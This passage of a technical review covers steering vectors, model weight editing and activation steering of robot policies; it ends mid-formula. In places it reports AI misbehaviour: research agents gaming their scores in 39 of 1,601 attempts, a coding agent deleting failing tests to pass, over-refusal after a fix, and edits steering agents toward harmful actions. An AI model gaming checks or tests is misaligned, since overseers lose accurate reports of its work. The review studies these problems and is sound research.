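Steering has been found to work better when the differences between individual positive and negative examples point in similar directions. Suppose two pairs of examples give the differences $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. Their average is $(3, 0)$, and both point roughly in that direction. The differences $(3, 4)$ and $(3, -4)$ have the same average, but neither points close to that direction. The cosine between the two differences is 0.8 in the first case and −0.28 in the second.

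This may explain an apparent conflict with Bas and Novak, who found that the gap between positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering worked (correlation −0.045). The size of the average gap doesn't measure whether the examples agree. Anyone with the recorded activations can check that agreement before steering. Bas and Novak also found that vectors made from more examples tolerated higher strengths, probably because averaging removes more noise.

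*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) groups failures by the model's activations before steering. In the most common group, which made up 30 to 90% of failures depending on the type of concept, the prompt's activations pointed against the steering direction. The researchers interpret this as the model not representing the concept for that prompt. Another 10 to 27% of failures occurred where the network was so sensitive to small disturbances that steering had almost no reliable effect.

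A single vector may also be too simple for the task. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) proposes that different inputs may need different steering strengths, and that the right direction may change with context. State-dependent methods, which researchers have tried on robots, instead calculate the steering vector from the current activations.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoder features

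A feature's direction in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also serve as a steering vector. This would save the user from collecting examples, since the SAE has already been trained. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works on two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features and tried to steer the models to include each one in their answers to ordinary instructions.

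The steering score runs from 0 to 2, and Wang and colleagues later used the same score. Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method detected a concept in text, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes small added matrices | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
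| Difference between averages, as in CAA | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting steered best, and even a plain difference between averages steered better than the SAE features. The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but was among the worst at steering, so a direction that detects a behaviour well may be a poor choice for changing it. Using labelled examples to pick better SAE features raised detection to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

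The SAEs may have scored poorly partly because of their labels. Wu and colleagues note that a program wrote these labels, which often describe particular words rather than broader ideas. A wrong label doesn't change what a feature does, but it can make the feature score zero.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) therefore relabelled the features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They gave a feature a tag if it was active on posts with that tag and mostly inactive on others. They dropped rare tags and features with little influence on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches for each site. They steered Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32 by setting a feature to a fixed value, chosen separately for each feature, instead of adding its direction.

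At several sites, the scores came close to the LoRA scores in *AxBench*, which were about 0.6 on this model, but prompting still did better. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their original labels, the scores were as low as in *AxBench*, so the *AxBench* results seem sound for the features Wu and colleagues tested.

Jørgensen and Hansen claim in the subtitle of their reply that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but their evidence does not fully support this. They took the LoRA scores from *AxBench* and did not run LoRA on their own topics. Prompting also scored higher on their topics than on those in *AxBench*, so their topics were probably easier. They describe *AxBench* as using one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept. The new method also did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

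The two papers also answer different questions. Jørgensen and Hansen show that a dictionary contains some features that steer well, and that these can be found using labelled data. *AxBench* gives a better idea of how likely a user is to find a good feature for one particular behaviour. Even a successful feature can steer clumsily, and Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering "controlled damage". With the "alcohol" feature active, for example, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly.

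Neither paper tried to remove a habit or steered an agent over many steps. Prompting also can't work on a maze solver or a chess network that doesn't accept instructions, so its lead in *AxBench* is irrelevant to them.

### Steering at a fork

CAA has a more basic problem with policies that react only to the current observation. In Poupart et al.'s grid world, $h_+ - h_- = 0$ at a fork, so CAA can capture only the consequences of the choice.

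This problem is less likely to affect language models, because what they write becomes part of their next input. CAA also reads activations after a choice, at the answer letter, but Panickssery and colleagues found that a model given the sycophantic letter usually went on to justify it, so having made the choice leads to more of the same behaviour. Persona vectors avoid the problem because the instructions used to create them differ from the start. A single irreversible action, such as deleting a file, is more like the fork.

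Policy Gradient Steering (PGS), the alternative from Poupart and colleagues, needs a temporary reward for the wanted behaviour and some recorded runs. It calculates which change in the activations would have made the better actions more likely:

$$v = \mathbb{E}\left[\rho_t\,\big(G_t - b(o_t)\big)\,\nabla_h \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)\right].$$

- The gradient $\nabla_h \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the direction in activation space that most increases the probability of the action taken at step $t$.
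- $G_t$ is the temporary reward from that step onwards, with later rewards counting for less.
- The baseline $b(o_t)$ is a typical value of $G_t$, so actions with better results than usual count in favour and the others count against.
- The ratio $\rho_t$ makes an approximate correction when a different policy produced the runs. Otherwise it equals 1.

Reinforcement learning ordinarily uses a gradient like this to change the weights. Here the gradient gives one vector $v$, which the program adds to the activations $h$ as $h + \alpha v$.

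At the fork, suppose the policy goes up with probability 0.43 and down with probability 0.57, and let $d$ be the direction that favours up over down. The gradient is $0.57d$ for going up and $-0.43d$ for going down. With a reward of 1 for the upper route, −1 for the lower and a baseline of zero, a run along the upper route contributes $0.57d$ and a run along the lower contributes $0.43d$. Their average is $0.5d$, which favours going up, although both runs had identical activations at the fork. Squares where one move is almost certain contribute little, because the gradient for that move is close to zero.

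The method also has a rule for the strength. If $\varepsilon$ is the KL divergence that the user is willing to allow between the old and new action probabilities, then

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{v^\top F v}}, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\left[g g^\top\right],$$

where $g$ is the same gradient as in the formula for $v$, and the average runs over actions drawn from the policy itself.

The curvature, $v^\top F v$, measures how sensitive the action probabilities are to a push along $v$. For small changes, the divergence is about $\frac{1}{2}\alpha^2 v^\top F v$, and setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives a strength of $\alpha = \sqrt{2\varepsilon / v^\top F v}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a curvature of 5, the strength is $\sqrt{0.2/5} = 0.2$. A curvature of 20 would halve it to 0.1. In the grid world, setting $\varepsilon = 0.1$ produced a measured divergence of 0.097, but the approximation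 becomes less reliable for larger changes.

For the results in the table, the researchers chose the steering strength by trial on separate validation runs. They steered towards the upper route, then reversed the sign to steer towards the lower one.

| Method | Upper route, steered up | Lower route, steered down | Path length, steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.43 | 0.57 | 4.36 |
| CAA | 0.41 | 0.52 | 4.33 |
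| PGS | 0.82 | 0.83 | 4.54 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.92 | 4.59 |

CAA made each route slightly less likely when it was meant to favour that route, though these changes are within the variation between repeated fits. PGS came close to fine-tuning. With one demonstration of each route, PGS again reached 0.82 for the upper route, while fine-tuning reached 0.78 and CAA 0.40. PGS acted on two layers and CAA on one, but the extra layer doesn't explain the gap, because PGS still reached 0.81 in a separate test on the layer that CAA used.

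The owner of the parcel robot could use PGS by giving a positive score to runs that go round the flower bed and a negative score to runs that cross it. If the robot never goes round the bed on its own, someone would have to demonstrate the detour first. Whoever calculates the vector also needs access to the network's gradients.

### Combining vectors

The simplest way to make several changes at once is to add their vectors, but this can go wrong if the vectors overlap. Suppose the vectors for "polite" and "agreeable" have length 1 and a cosine of 0.6. Adding each at strength 5 moves the activations by $5 + 5 \times 0.6 = 8$ along each vector's direction, which may be enough to damage the text.

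*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes two ways to limit this: removing the overlap before adding the vectors, or averaging vectors of equal length. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work in which plain addition succeeded for nearly perpendicular vectors. It also cites a study that found that the directions for the Big Five personality traits are not independent. Removing the overlap between related traits may therefore remove part of what the user asked for.

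Poupart and colleagues tested combinations in chess. They used Maia-1500, a network trained to predict the moves of human players rated 1500, and fork, pin and skewer puzzles. A fork is a move that attacks two pieces at once. For each kind of puzzle, they calculated a PGS vector from 40 puzzles, with a reward of 1 for the correct move, and allowed a divergence of 0.1.

| Method | Numbers stored for all three | Gain from one change | Gain from all three together |
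|---|---|---|---|
| PGS | 1,152 | 0.403 | 0.804 |
| LoRA | 46,080 | 0.378 | 0.803 |
| Fine-tuning | 663,552 | 0.382 | 0.807 |

The gain is the average increase in the logarithm of the correct move's probability on new puzzles. A gain of 0.403 multiplies that probability by about 1.5, and 0.804 multiplies it by about 2.2. PGS matched fine-tuning while storing less than 1/500 as many numbers. The best method varied across versions of Maia for weaker and stronger players, but PGS stayed close to the best.

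Combining the vectors increased the gain on all three kinds of puzzle. Even in the least favourable combination, the gain was about 1.5 times that from the puzzle's own vector alone. This suggests that the vectors have much in common. By the approximation used in the strength rule, three vectors with independent effects would produce a combined divergence of 0.3, and three identical ones would produce 0.9. The measured value was 0.69. The vectors may largely share a general push towards tactical moves, which would make this an easy test of combination. Two conflicting wishes, such as attacking more and taking fewer risks, would be harder to combine.

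The choice of layer also mattered. In the network's final, move-choosing part, each vector gave a small gain alone, but together they made the correct moves less likely. Poupart and colleagues caution that the gains, which are only on puzzles, don't measure playing strength.

### Football and the problem of credit

In simulated football, the researchers steered four teams whose trained policies already played in different styles. Steering worked most clearly on a team that specialised in pressing and seldom passed. PGS raised its passing attempts from 12.8 to 64.0 per match and its completed passes from 6.0 to 29.8. About 47% of attempts succeeded both before and after, so the team passed more often but no more accurately. LoRA did about as well, with 32.0 completed passes, while fine-tuning with the same allowed divergence resulted in 4.8. Vectors calculated from matches against one opponent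 also increased passing against the others.

The results were much less consistent when the researchers tried three goals on all four teams. Each cell in the table gives the average per match before and after steering towards the goal in that column.

| Team | Completed passes | Possession regained | Shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive passing | 116.0 → 133.6 | 26.0 → 25.6 | 7.2 → 5.6 |
| Passing on the flanks | 70.2 → 28.2 | 35.6 → 35.0 | 9.4 → 13.4 |
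| Group pressure | 6.0 → 12.0 | 91.6 → 86.2 | 10.6 → 9.4 |
| Offensive passing | 49.2 → 64.4 | 40.8 → 42.6 | 23.6 → 15.2 |

The average rose in only five of the twelve cases. Most of the changes are small compared with the variation between matches, and each average covers just five matches, so these changes could be due to chance. But the team that passes on the flanks completed 60% fewer passes when steered to complete more, a drop too large to dismiss as chance. Steering the pressing team towards the same goal as in the first test improved it much less this time, because the vector came from a different selection of play.

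Poupart and colleagues consider the choice of runs a central difficulty in steering teams. Regaining the ball, for example, depends on several players, which makes it hard to tell whose actions deserve the credit. Timing makes credit hard to assign even for passes. One set of tests varied how quickly later rewards lose value. The pressing team completed 7.4 passes without steering and 29.8 when each step of delay cut a reward to a quarter of its value. It completed 8.8 when only immediate rewards counted, presumably because a pass reaches its target some steps after the kick. When all later rewards counted fully, it completed 7.2, since everything the team had done before a pass then shared the credit.

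## Can a behaviour be rewritten in the weights?

If someone moves a steered parcel robot's policy to a machine without the steering program, the robot drives through the flowers again. A weight edit is stored in the network itself, so it needs no extra program. Most research on small, targeted edits concerns single facts in language models, such as who runs a company. It is less clear how well the same methods change an agent's behaviour.

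### One entry in a layer

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. The block turns its input into a long list of numbers $k$ and multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$ to get its output, $v = Wk$. Editing research treats the matrix as a store, in which $k$ is a key and $v$ is the value it retrieves. *MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the key as encoding a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", and the value as encoding the answer. The same weights act on every key, so the store has no separate slot for each fact.

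To make the key $k$ retrieve a new value $v^*$, the smallest possible change to the weights is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}.$$

The correction in brackets is the wanted output minus the current one. The rest of the fraction applies this correction to each input in proportion to how far the input points along $k$. Researchers call this a rank-one update because the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row.

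Suppose $W$ is the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and take $k = (1, 0)$ and $v^* = (0, 1)$. The correction is $(-1, 1)$, and the new matrix is

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The input $(1, 0)$ now gives $(0, 1)$, as intended. The input $(0, 1)$ still gives $(0, 1)$ because it is perpendicular to the key. But $(0.6, 0.8)$, which used to come back unchanged, now gives $(0, 1.4)$, because the edit adds 0.6 times the correction to it.

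Leakage is a side effect of such an edit, but the edit can't generalise without it. If the key comes from a moment when the coding agent is about to delete a failing test, the edit also acts at other moments with similar activations, and in some of those, deleting a file may be the right thing to do. The CoinRun edit was the special case $v^* = 0$, which removes the layer's response to the buzzsaw direction.

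### ROME and MEMIT

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. It supplies the parts that the formula leaves open.

1. To choose a layer, ROME uses causal tracing, which disturbs the model's activations and then restores them piece by piece to find the ones that bring back the right answer.
2. The key is the input to that layer's matrix at the last token of the subject's name.
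3. Gradient descent finds a value that makes the model give the new answer. As *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) explains, this search also samples inputs whose outputs should stay the same.
4. ROME adds the resulting rank-one matrix to the weights.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same steps to a language model with a different architecture.

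ROME and its successors also try to protect the keys that the model uses on ordinary text. Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates*, write the general problem as finding the change $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\|(W + \Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta K_0\|^2 + \lambda \|\Delta\|^2.$$

$K_1$ holds the keys to edit, $V_1$ holds their new values, and $K_0$ holds a sample of keys to protect. The first term installs the edits, the second penalises any effect on the protected keys, and the third keeps the change small.

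In the two-number example, suppose that $(0.6, 0.8)$ needs protection and $\lambda$ is close to zero. The best edit then leaves $(0.6, 0.8)$ as it was and still turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$. However, it moves the damage to the input $(0, 1)$, which the simpler edit did not affect and which now gives $(0.75, 0.25)$. Real layers have thousands of dimensions and therefore more room, but each protected key uses some of it.

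MEMIT, a 2022 follow-up to ROME, edits many facts at once and spreads the correction over several layers. The original experiments used models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters for ROME, and 6 and 20 billion for MEMIT.

ROME was intended for studying how models store facts, not for large-scale use. Its edits work in only one direction, so a model that learns that Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle needs a second edit to learn that the Space Needle is Seattle's iconic landmark. ROME's developers had not investigated other kinds of learned belief, such as logical or spatial ones.

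### A thousand edits in a row

Users will usually want more than one correction over a model's lifetime. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested up to 1,000 corrections per dataset, made one after another, under conditions meant to resemble real use. Across all methods except one, the edited models gave the corrected answer an average of 9.3% of the time. FT-M, a form of fine-tuning restricted to chosen layers, reached 40.5%. The tests stopped at 1,000 corrections because existing methods do significantly worse with more.

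One response, used by AlphaEdit (2024), is to remove the part of each update that would affect the protected keys. According to Maksimov and colleagues, this makes long sequences of edits much more stable.

Many of the largest models pose a further problem because they use a mixture of experts. Each layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. An edit in one layer changes what the routers in later layers receive, so they may pick different experts for a token. Gu and colleagues therefore adapted AlphaEdit's idea to each expert separately. They made 1,000 factual edits in batches of 50 to two models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token, and GPT-OSS-20B, which uses 4 of 32. The table gives success rates in percent on one of their two sets of facts. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA.

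| Model and method | Edited prompts | Rephrased prompts | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before editing | 13.3 | 15.1 | 84.5 |
| Qwen, fine-tuning | 80.7 | 64.0 | 41.4 |
| Qwen, AdaLoRA | 51.9 | 49.8 | 48.1 |
| Qwen, MoEEdit | 99.3 | 94.1 | 81.0 |
| GPT-OSS, before editing | 11.8 | 14.7 | 84.5 |
| GPT-OSS, fine-tuning | 83.4 | 58.4 | 55.7 |
| GPT-OSS, AdaLoRA | 62.4 | 55.0 | 43.7 |
| GPT-OSS, MoEEdit | 95.9 | 44.1 | 81.1 |

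MoEEdit left unrelated facts almost intact on both models, but on GPT-OSS its edits carried over to fewer than half of the rephrased prompts, a lower rate than with fine-tuning. That would be a serious weakness in a behaviour edit, because the wording usually differs each time a habit appears.

The team also compared the experts chosen before and after editing, measuring overlap as the number chosen both times divided by the number chosen at either time. On unrelated prompts in Qwen, the overlap in later layers was 87 to 90% with MoEEdit and 16 to 27% with AdaLoRA. At 16%, about two of a token's eight experts stay the same. Protecting the keys explains only part of this difference, because MoEEdit's overlap was still about 73% without that protection, well above every other method. MoEEdit also spread its changes over five layers, while the other methods were limited to one.

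Maksimov and colleagues first tried a more direct adaptation of MEMIT. The exact solution requires inverting a matrix with one row for every number in every expert's key. With 128 experts and keys of 1,000 numbers, that is 128,000 rows. An algebraic identity made the calculation practical by reducing this to one row per edit, or 50 rows for a batch of 50, but the edits were not competitive. The researchers attribute this to treating all the experts as one long matrix. Their final method takes the structure across experts into account, and it matched the quality of strong existing methods while running up to six times as fast.

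### From facts to behaviours

To edit a fact, ROME takes its key from the last token of the subject's name. A habit such as deleting failing tests has no such token and can appear in any project, after thousands of tokens of earlier work, so anyone applying ROME to it has to choose a substitute token. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests fact-editing methods on moral judgements, uses the last token of the phrase that describes the action. It also uses the editing software's default layer and skips causal tracing, so nothing in the procedure checks that this layer stores the model's moral judgements. The main tests used GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, with a smaller trial of ROME on Llama-2-7B.

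Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, tried to edit the ethical behaviour of language-model agents. They adapted a method for editing facts, using a situation in place of the fact's subject and an action in place of its answer. In one situation, a student discussing a finished project with their group can either give teammates credit, which is the good action, or exaggerate their own part, which is the bad one. Other edits changed the model's judgement of an action instead of the action. The full test set has 1,001 scenarios.

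ROME and FT-M reliably produced the chosen action, good or harmful, in nine open-weight models. Writing the desired behaviour into the prompt gave more varied results. Prompting was the only option for 20 commercial models, whose weights were unavailable, and it worked better for good behaviour than for harmful.

A single edit also changed the models' answers in other moral scenarios. Huang and colleagues present this as a way to change an agent's morals as a whole. But their formal definition of the task requires the edited model to behave exactly as before outside the target situation, so by that definition the wider change is a failure of specificity. A user who wants an agent to share credit with its teammates may not want the same edit to change its answers about euthanasia, which another scenario covered.

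Tests of general ability showed almost no sign of this. In Llama-3-8B, average scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning moved by at most 1.2 percentage points. The unedited model scored 99.6% on one of them, a set of school mathematics problems. That is surprisingly high for a model of this size, so the test may have been too lenient to reveal damage. The result fits Goyal and Daumé III's argument that side effects are most likely to appear in the behaviours closest to the target.

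These "agents" only answered questions about what they would do. They did not use tools or act over many steps, and a model that says it would share credit may not do so when it writes the project report. The weight edit to the robot policy that misread an instruction is better evidence that a small change can alter real actions.

### Training a habit out

Training can find a weight change from examples, without anyone choosing a key. A low-rank adapter such as LoRA replaces $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ has a few columns and $A$ has the same number of rows. With one column and one row, this has the same form as ROME's update, but gradient descent finds both the column and the row. For a 4,000 by 16,000 weight matrix, an adapter with eight columns in $B$ and eight rows in $A$ has 160,000 numbers, compared with 64 million in the full matrix. A developer can store the adapter separately and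 remove it later.

AdaLoRA did poorly in the mixture-of-experts tests, where it had to learn 1,000 unrelated facts in sequence, a task that suits adapters badly. On Qwen, it reduced success on the second set of facts from 41% to under 4%. Adapters are better suited to changing one habit from many examples. LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning on the chess puzzles, and Huang and colleagues found it roughly as effective as the other editing methods.

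Another approach, task arithmetic, adds or subtracts differences between weights. To remove a habit, a developer fine-tunes a copy of the model until it shows the habit more strongly, then moves the original the opposite way:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{habit}} - \theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\alpha$ for the strength. This needs only examples of the unwanted behaviour, which a user with a complaint probably already has. But the difference contains everything else the copy learned, such as the programming style of the examples. A network's output is also not proportional to its weights, so reversing a change to the weights need not reverse its effect on behaviour.

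Unlearning in reinforcement learning instead aims to remove what an agent learned from particular experience, such as one training environment. It is better suited to making an agent forget someone's house than to removing a habit they dislike. Even if the parcel robot forgot every garden it had trained in, its reward would still favour the shortcut, so further training would probably bring the habit back.

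*On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Carmel and Katz, 2023) addresses that cause by changing the reward. An expert labels recorded decisions as desirable or undesirable, and a program fits a decision tree to the labels. The agent then trains again, and the program lowers the reward whenever the tree classifies a decision as undesirable. With a setting of 0.1, a reward of 2 becomes 0.2 and a penalty of −2 becomes −20. Carmel and Katz tried this on three agents.

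| Agent | Unwanted behaviour | Labelled decisions | Reduction | Extra training time | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, which sets how fast a computer sends data | Slows down on a nearly clear network | 22,000 | about 60% | up to 38% | Same or higher |
| Traffic lights at a junction | Gives green to empty lanes while others are jammed | 96,000 | 89% | 11% per episode | Higher |
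| Snake, a video game | Turns away from an apple with no obstacle near | 21,500 | 93% | about 1% | 1.5% lower |

A person can also read the tree and correct it before the new training begins. This worked best when the tree's questions suited the task. The traffic tree grew from 10 levels to 20 and became harder to interpret when it used questions designed for Snake.

The case for the method is that experts can often recognise a bad decision without being able to state a rule, but the experiments did not test this because the researchers used their own rules to produce the labels. For Aurora, the rule included a threshold of 1.2 on ten recent network readings, and the tree learned thresholds of 1.195 and 1.2. The researchers could have put the rule directly into the reward. The three habits also worked against the agents' original goals, so they were probably easier to remove than the robot's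 shortcut, which earns reward.

Multiplying the reward also has no effect when the reward is zero, so the method can't discourage a bad step by an agent that receives its reward only at the end of a run, as many language-model agents do. Subtracting a fixed penalty would avoid this, and Carmel and Katz note that their tree could work with other ways of changing the reward.

### Automated repair of ten failures

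With all these methods, someone still has to choose a training procedure and try it out. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an AI agent that does this for safety failures such as sycophancy. A larger study from the same Anthropic fellowship programme, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), gave AI agents ten failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and obedience to instructions hidden in a document.

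For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and trained a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program then scored the result, and the agent tried again. The agents never saw the test questions and could not train the model on a stronger model's answers.

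The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model starts at 0.6 on a test where 1 is perfect and reaches 0.8, the share is one half. Each failure had three to five tests, and the program took the geometric mean of their shares, so a method that left any one test unimproved scored zero.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had not known about. The fixes still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced nearly all the failures in simulated conversations. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. This comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

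The agents proposed 1,601 methods over the whole study. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on examples of good answers, was the main technique in 56% of them. Another 28% mainly used preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning was rare because of the half-hour limit. About 63% of the methods also included something to keep the model close to its original behaviour, such as a KL penalty or a sample of ordinary training data, and 24% added activation steering.

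In the work on sycophancy, the agents' best score was 6.0% when they could use only supervised fine-tuning. It rose to 18.7% when they could also use self-distillation, in which a model trains to match its own answer probabilities in a better-behaved state, and to 26.4% with no restrictions. Each figure comes from one run, so the differences are approximate. The winning method steered the model away from sycophancy and then trained an unsteered copy to match it. A developer could use the same method to test a change as a steering vector and make it permanent only if it works.

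The methods needed little training data. The median training set ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination, and larger sets mostly did not produce better scores. In a separate trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% in automated audits, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.

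The fixes reduced performance on a test of following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The methods still passed the study's check on general ability, but that check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. When the agents worked on ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring attempt reached 48.0, but the researchers' rules excluded it because the model had begun to refuse too many harmless requests. The best permitted attempt scored 21.6.

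A user of such a system would have to supply good tests instead of a training method. One test isn't enough, because Chen and colleagues found that fixes developed against a single benchmark did not generalise. They also point out that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each attempt far slower to score. The agents doing the repairs also needed monitoring, because the team caught them cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. None of the reported results came from cheating.

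### Data, persistence and reversal

The methods differ in what a user must provide and in how easily someone can take the change back.

| Edit | Data needed | What could wear it away | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME or MEMIT | A prompt and new answer per edit, plus ordinary text | Later edits | Subtract the stored update |
| Adapter | Examples of the wanted behaviour | Later training or edits | Remove the adapter |
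| Task arithmetic | Examples of the unwanted behaviour | Later training or edits | Add the difference back |
| Retraining with a decision tree | Tens of thousands of labelled decisions and a simulator | Later training without the tree | Restore the old weights |
| Automated fine-tuning | Several tests, plus hundreds or thousands of examples | Later training | Restore the old weights |

A single ROME edit is the easiest to reverse. It adds the product of a column and a row to the 4,000 by 16,000 matrix, so anyone who has kept those 20,000 numbers can subtract the product and restore the old weights almost exactly. Even without that record, the update may leave a recognisable pattern. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the update's rank-one form to look for edited layers.

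An edit is harder to undo once others have followed it. The program calculates the second correction for weights that already contain the first, so removing only the first makes the second wrong by exactly the amount the first had changed the output for the second's key. A developer who wants to withdraw one old edit may have to recalculate all the later ones.

The largest gap in the evidence for agents is whether edits last. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Developers may well train a coding agent further after an edit, and if deleting a failing test still earns the reward for a passing test suite, the agent can relearn the habit.

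## Do activation edits work on robots?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a language model that also accepts images and has learned to control a robot. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the model receives a camera image, joint readings and a written instruction, and returns an action chunk, a short series of movements to carry out in order. Its layers work like those of a text model, so researchers can steer it in similar ways. But a bad edit can cause a physical mistake, such as dropping a mug, rather than an odd sentence.

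Models differ in how they produce movements. OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, writes each movement as seven tokens, each of which selects one of 256 values. If a token covers sideways motion from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart. π0.5 instead uses a second, smaller network, called an action expert, to turn random noise into movements. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) explains that training mixes noise $x_0$ with a demonstrated chunk of movements $x_1$, and the expert learns to predict $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. To move the robot, the expert starts with fresh noise and changes it in small steps along the directions it predicts.

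The VLAs in this section (OpenVLA, π0-FAST, π0.5 and X-VLA) learned by imitating demonstrations. The only policy here that learned by reinforcement learning flies small drones and is not a VLA. But two of the steering methods use rewards of their own.

### Amplifying the neurons for "slow"

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) was the first steering study on VLAs. It works on the feed-forward blocks, which ROME also edits. Each neuron in a block scales its own fixed vector $w_i$ by its activation and adds the result to the block's output. The method has three steps.

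1. Pass each vector $w_i$ through the model's output layer. This gives a ranked list of the tokens that the neuron makes more likely.
2. Group neurons whose lists share a theme, either by hand or with a clustering program. The list for one neuron in the "low" group begins with variants of "low" and "lower".
3. While the robot runs, replace the activation of every neuron in the group with a fixed number $\alpha$.

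Activation edits can work on a robot only if its model still represents words internally, even though it now outputs only movements. Häon and colleagues found that robot training had repurposed fewer than 25% of the feed-forward neurons for actions, and that neurons with a recognisable theme were about as common as before.

One simulation experiment tested steering on OpenVLA across ten long household tasks, with ten runs per task for each setting. The robot's gripper moved 27.73% farther on average with "fast" neurons amplified than with "slow" ones. However, the standardised effect ranged from −0.091 to 1.419, so in at least one setting the difference was tiny and in the wrong direction. Amplifying "up" neurons in the second half of the network raised the gripper about twelve times as much as amplifying them in the first half.

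The researchers then tested a real arm running π0-FAST, a VLA with 3 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the model on 75 demonstrations in which a person put a toy penguin in a basket, carrying it at a low, medium or high level. The instruction never mentioned height. Setting the activations of six "low" neurons to 10 produced the lowest paths over ten runs. Setting the "high" neurons made little difference.

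In a second task, steering the "slow" neurons made the model choose smaller movements, and steering the "fast" neurons again had little effect. But in this test the arm carried out only the unsteered movements, while the program recorded what the steered model would have done, so the test can't show whether a slowed robot still finishes the job.

In both tasks, adding a word to the instruction had less effect than steering. This was a weak test of prompting, because the new instruction read "low place penguin in basket" and the model had been fine-tuned on a single fixed wording. The fine-tuning data also included low and slow movements, so steering selected a style the model had already learned.

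### Why a constant push can spoil the task

Raising the arm is useful while a robot carries a mug across a table, but not when it has to put the mug into a microwave. In a simulation of this task, a fixed activation edit made the arm hit the top of the microwave. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) therefore adjust the edit as the robot moves. They also point out that speed has to be measured across several moments, while OpenVLA chooses each movement from the current observation alone. A program outside the model therefore has to measure the speed.

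Their simpler controller is a PID controller, a standard engineering tool that reacts at every step to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing.

1. Measure the gripper's height or speed, $c_t$.
2. Subtract it from the target $c^*$ to get the error, $e_t = c^* - c_t$.
3. Calculate the steering strength:

$$\alpha_t = 4\,e_t + 0.5\sum_{\tau \le t} e_\tau + (e_t - e_{t-1}).$$

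4. Limit the strength to between 0 and 20, and set ten chosen neurons to that value.
5. Let the model choose a movement, carry it out and measure again.

Suppose the target height is 1 metre and the gripper is at 0.6, so the error is 0.4. If the previous error was 0.45 and all the errors so far add up to 2, the strength is $1.6 + 1 - 0.05 = 2.55$. The first term shrinks as the arm rises. The second grows if the arm stays too low, and the third reduces the strength when the error is falling quickly, to avoid overshooting.

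This controller takes no account of whether the robot is about to fail its task. Babu and colleagues therefore trained a second one by reinforcement learning. It receives the activations of the ten neurons, their latest changes, its own previous settings and the time elapsed, and it sets a separate strength for each neuron. Its reward is

$$r_t = r_{\text{steer}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{task}},$$

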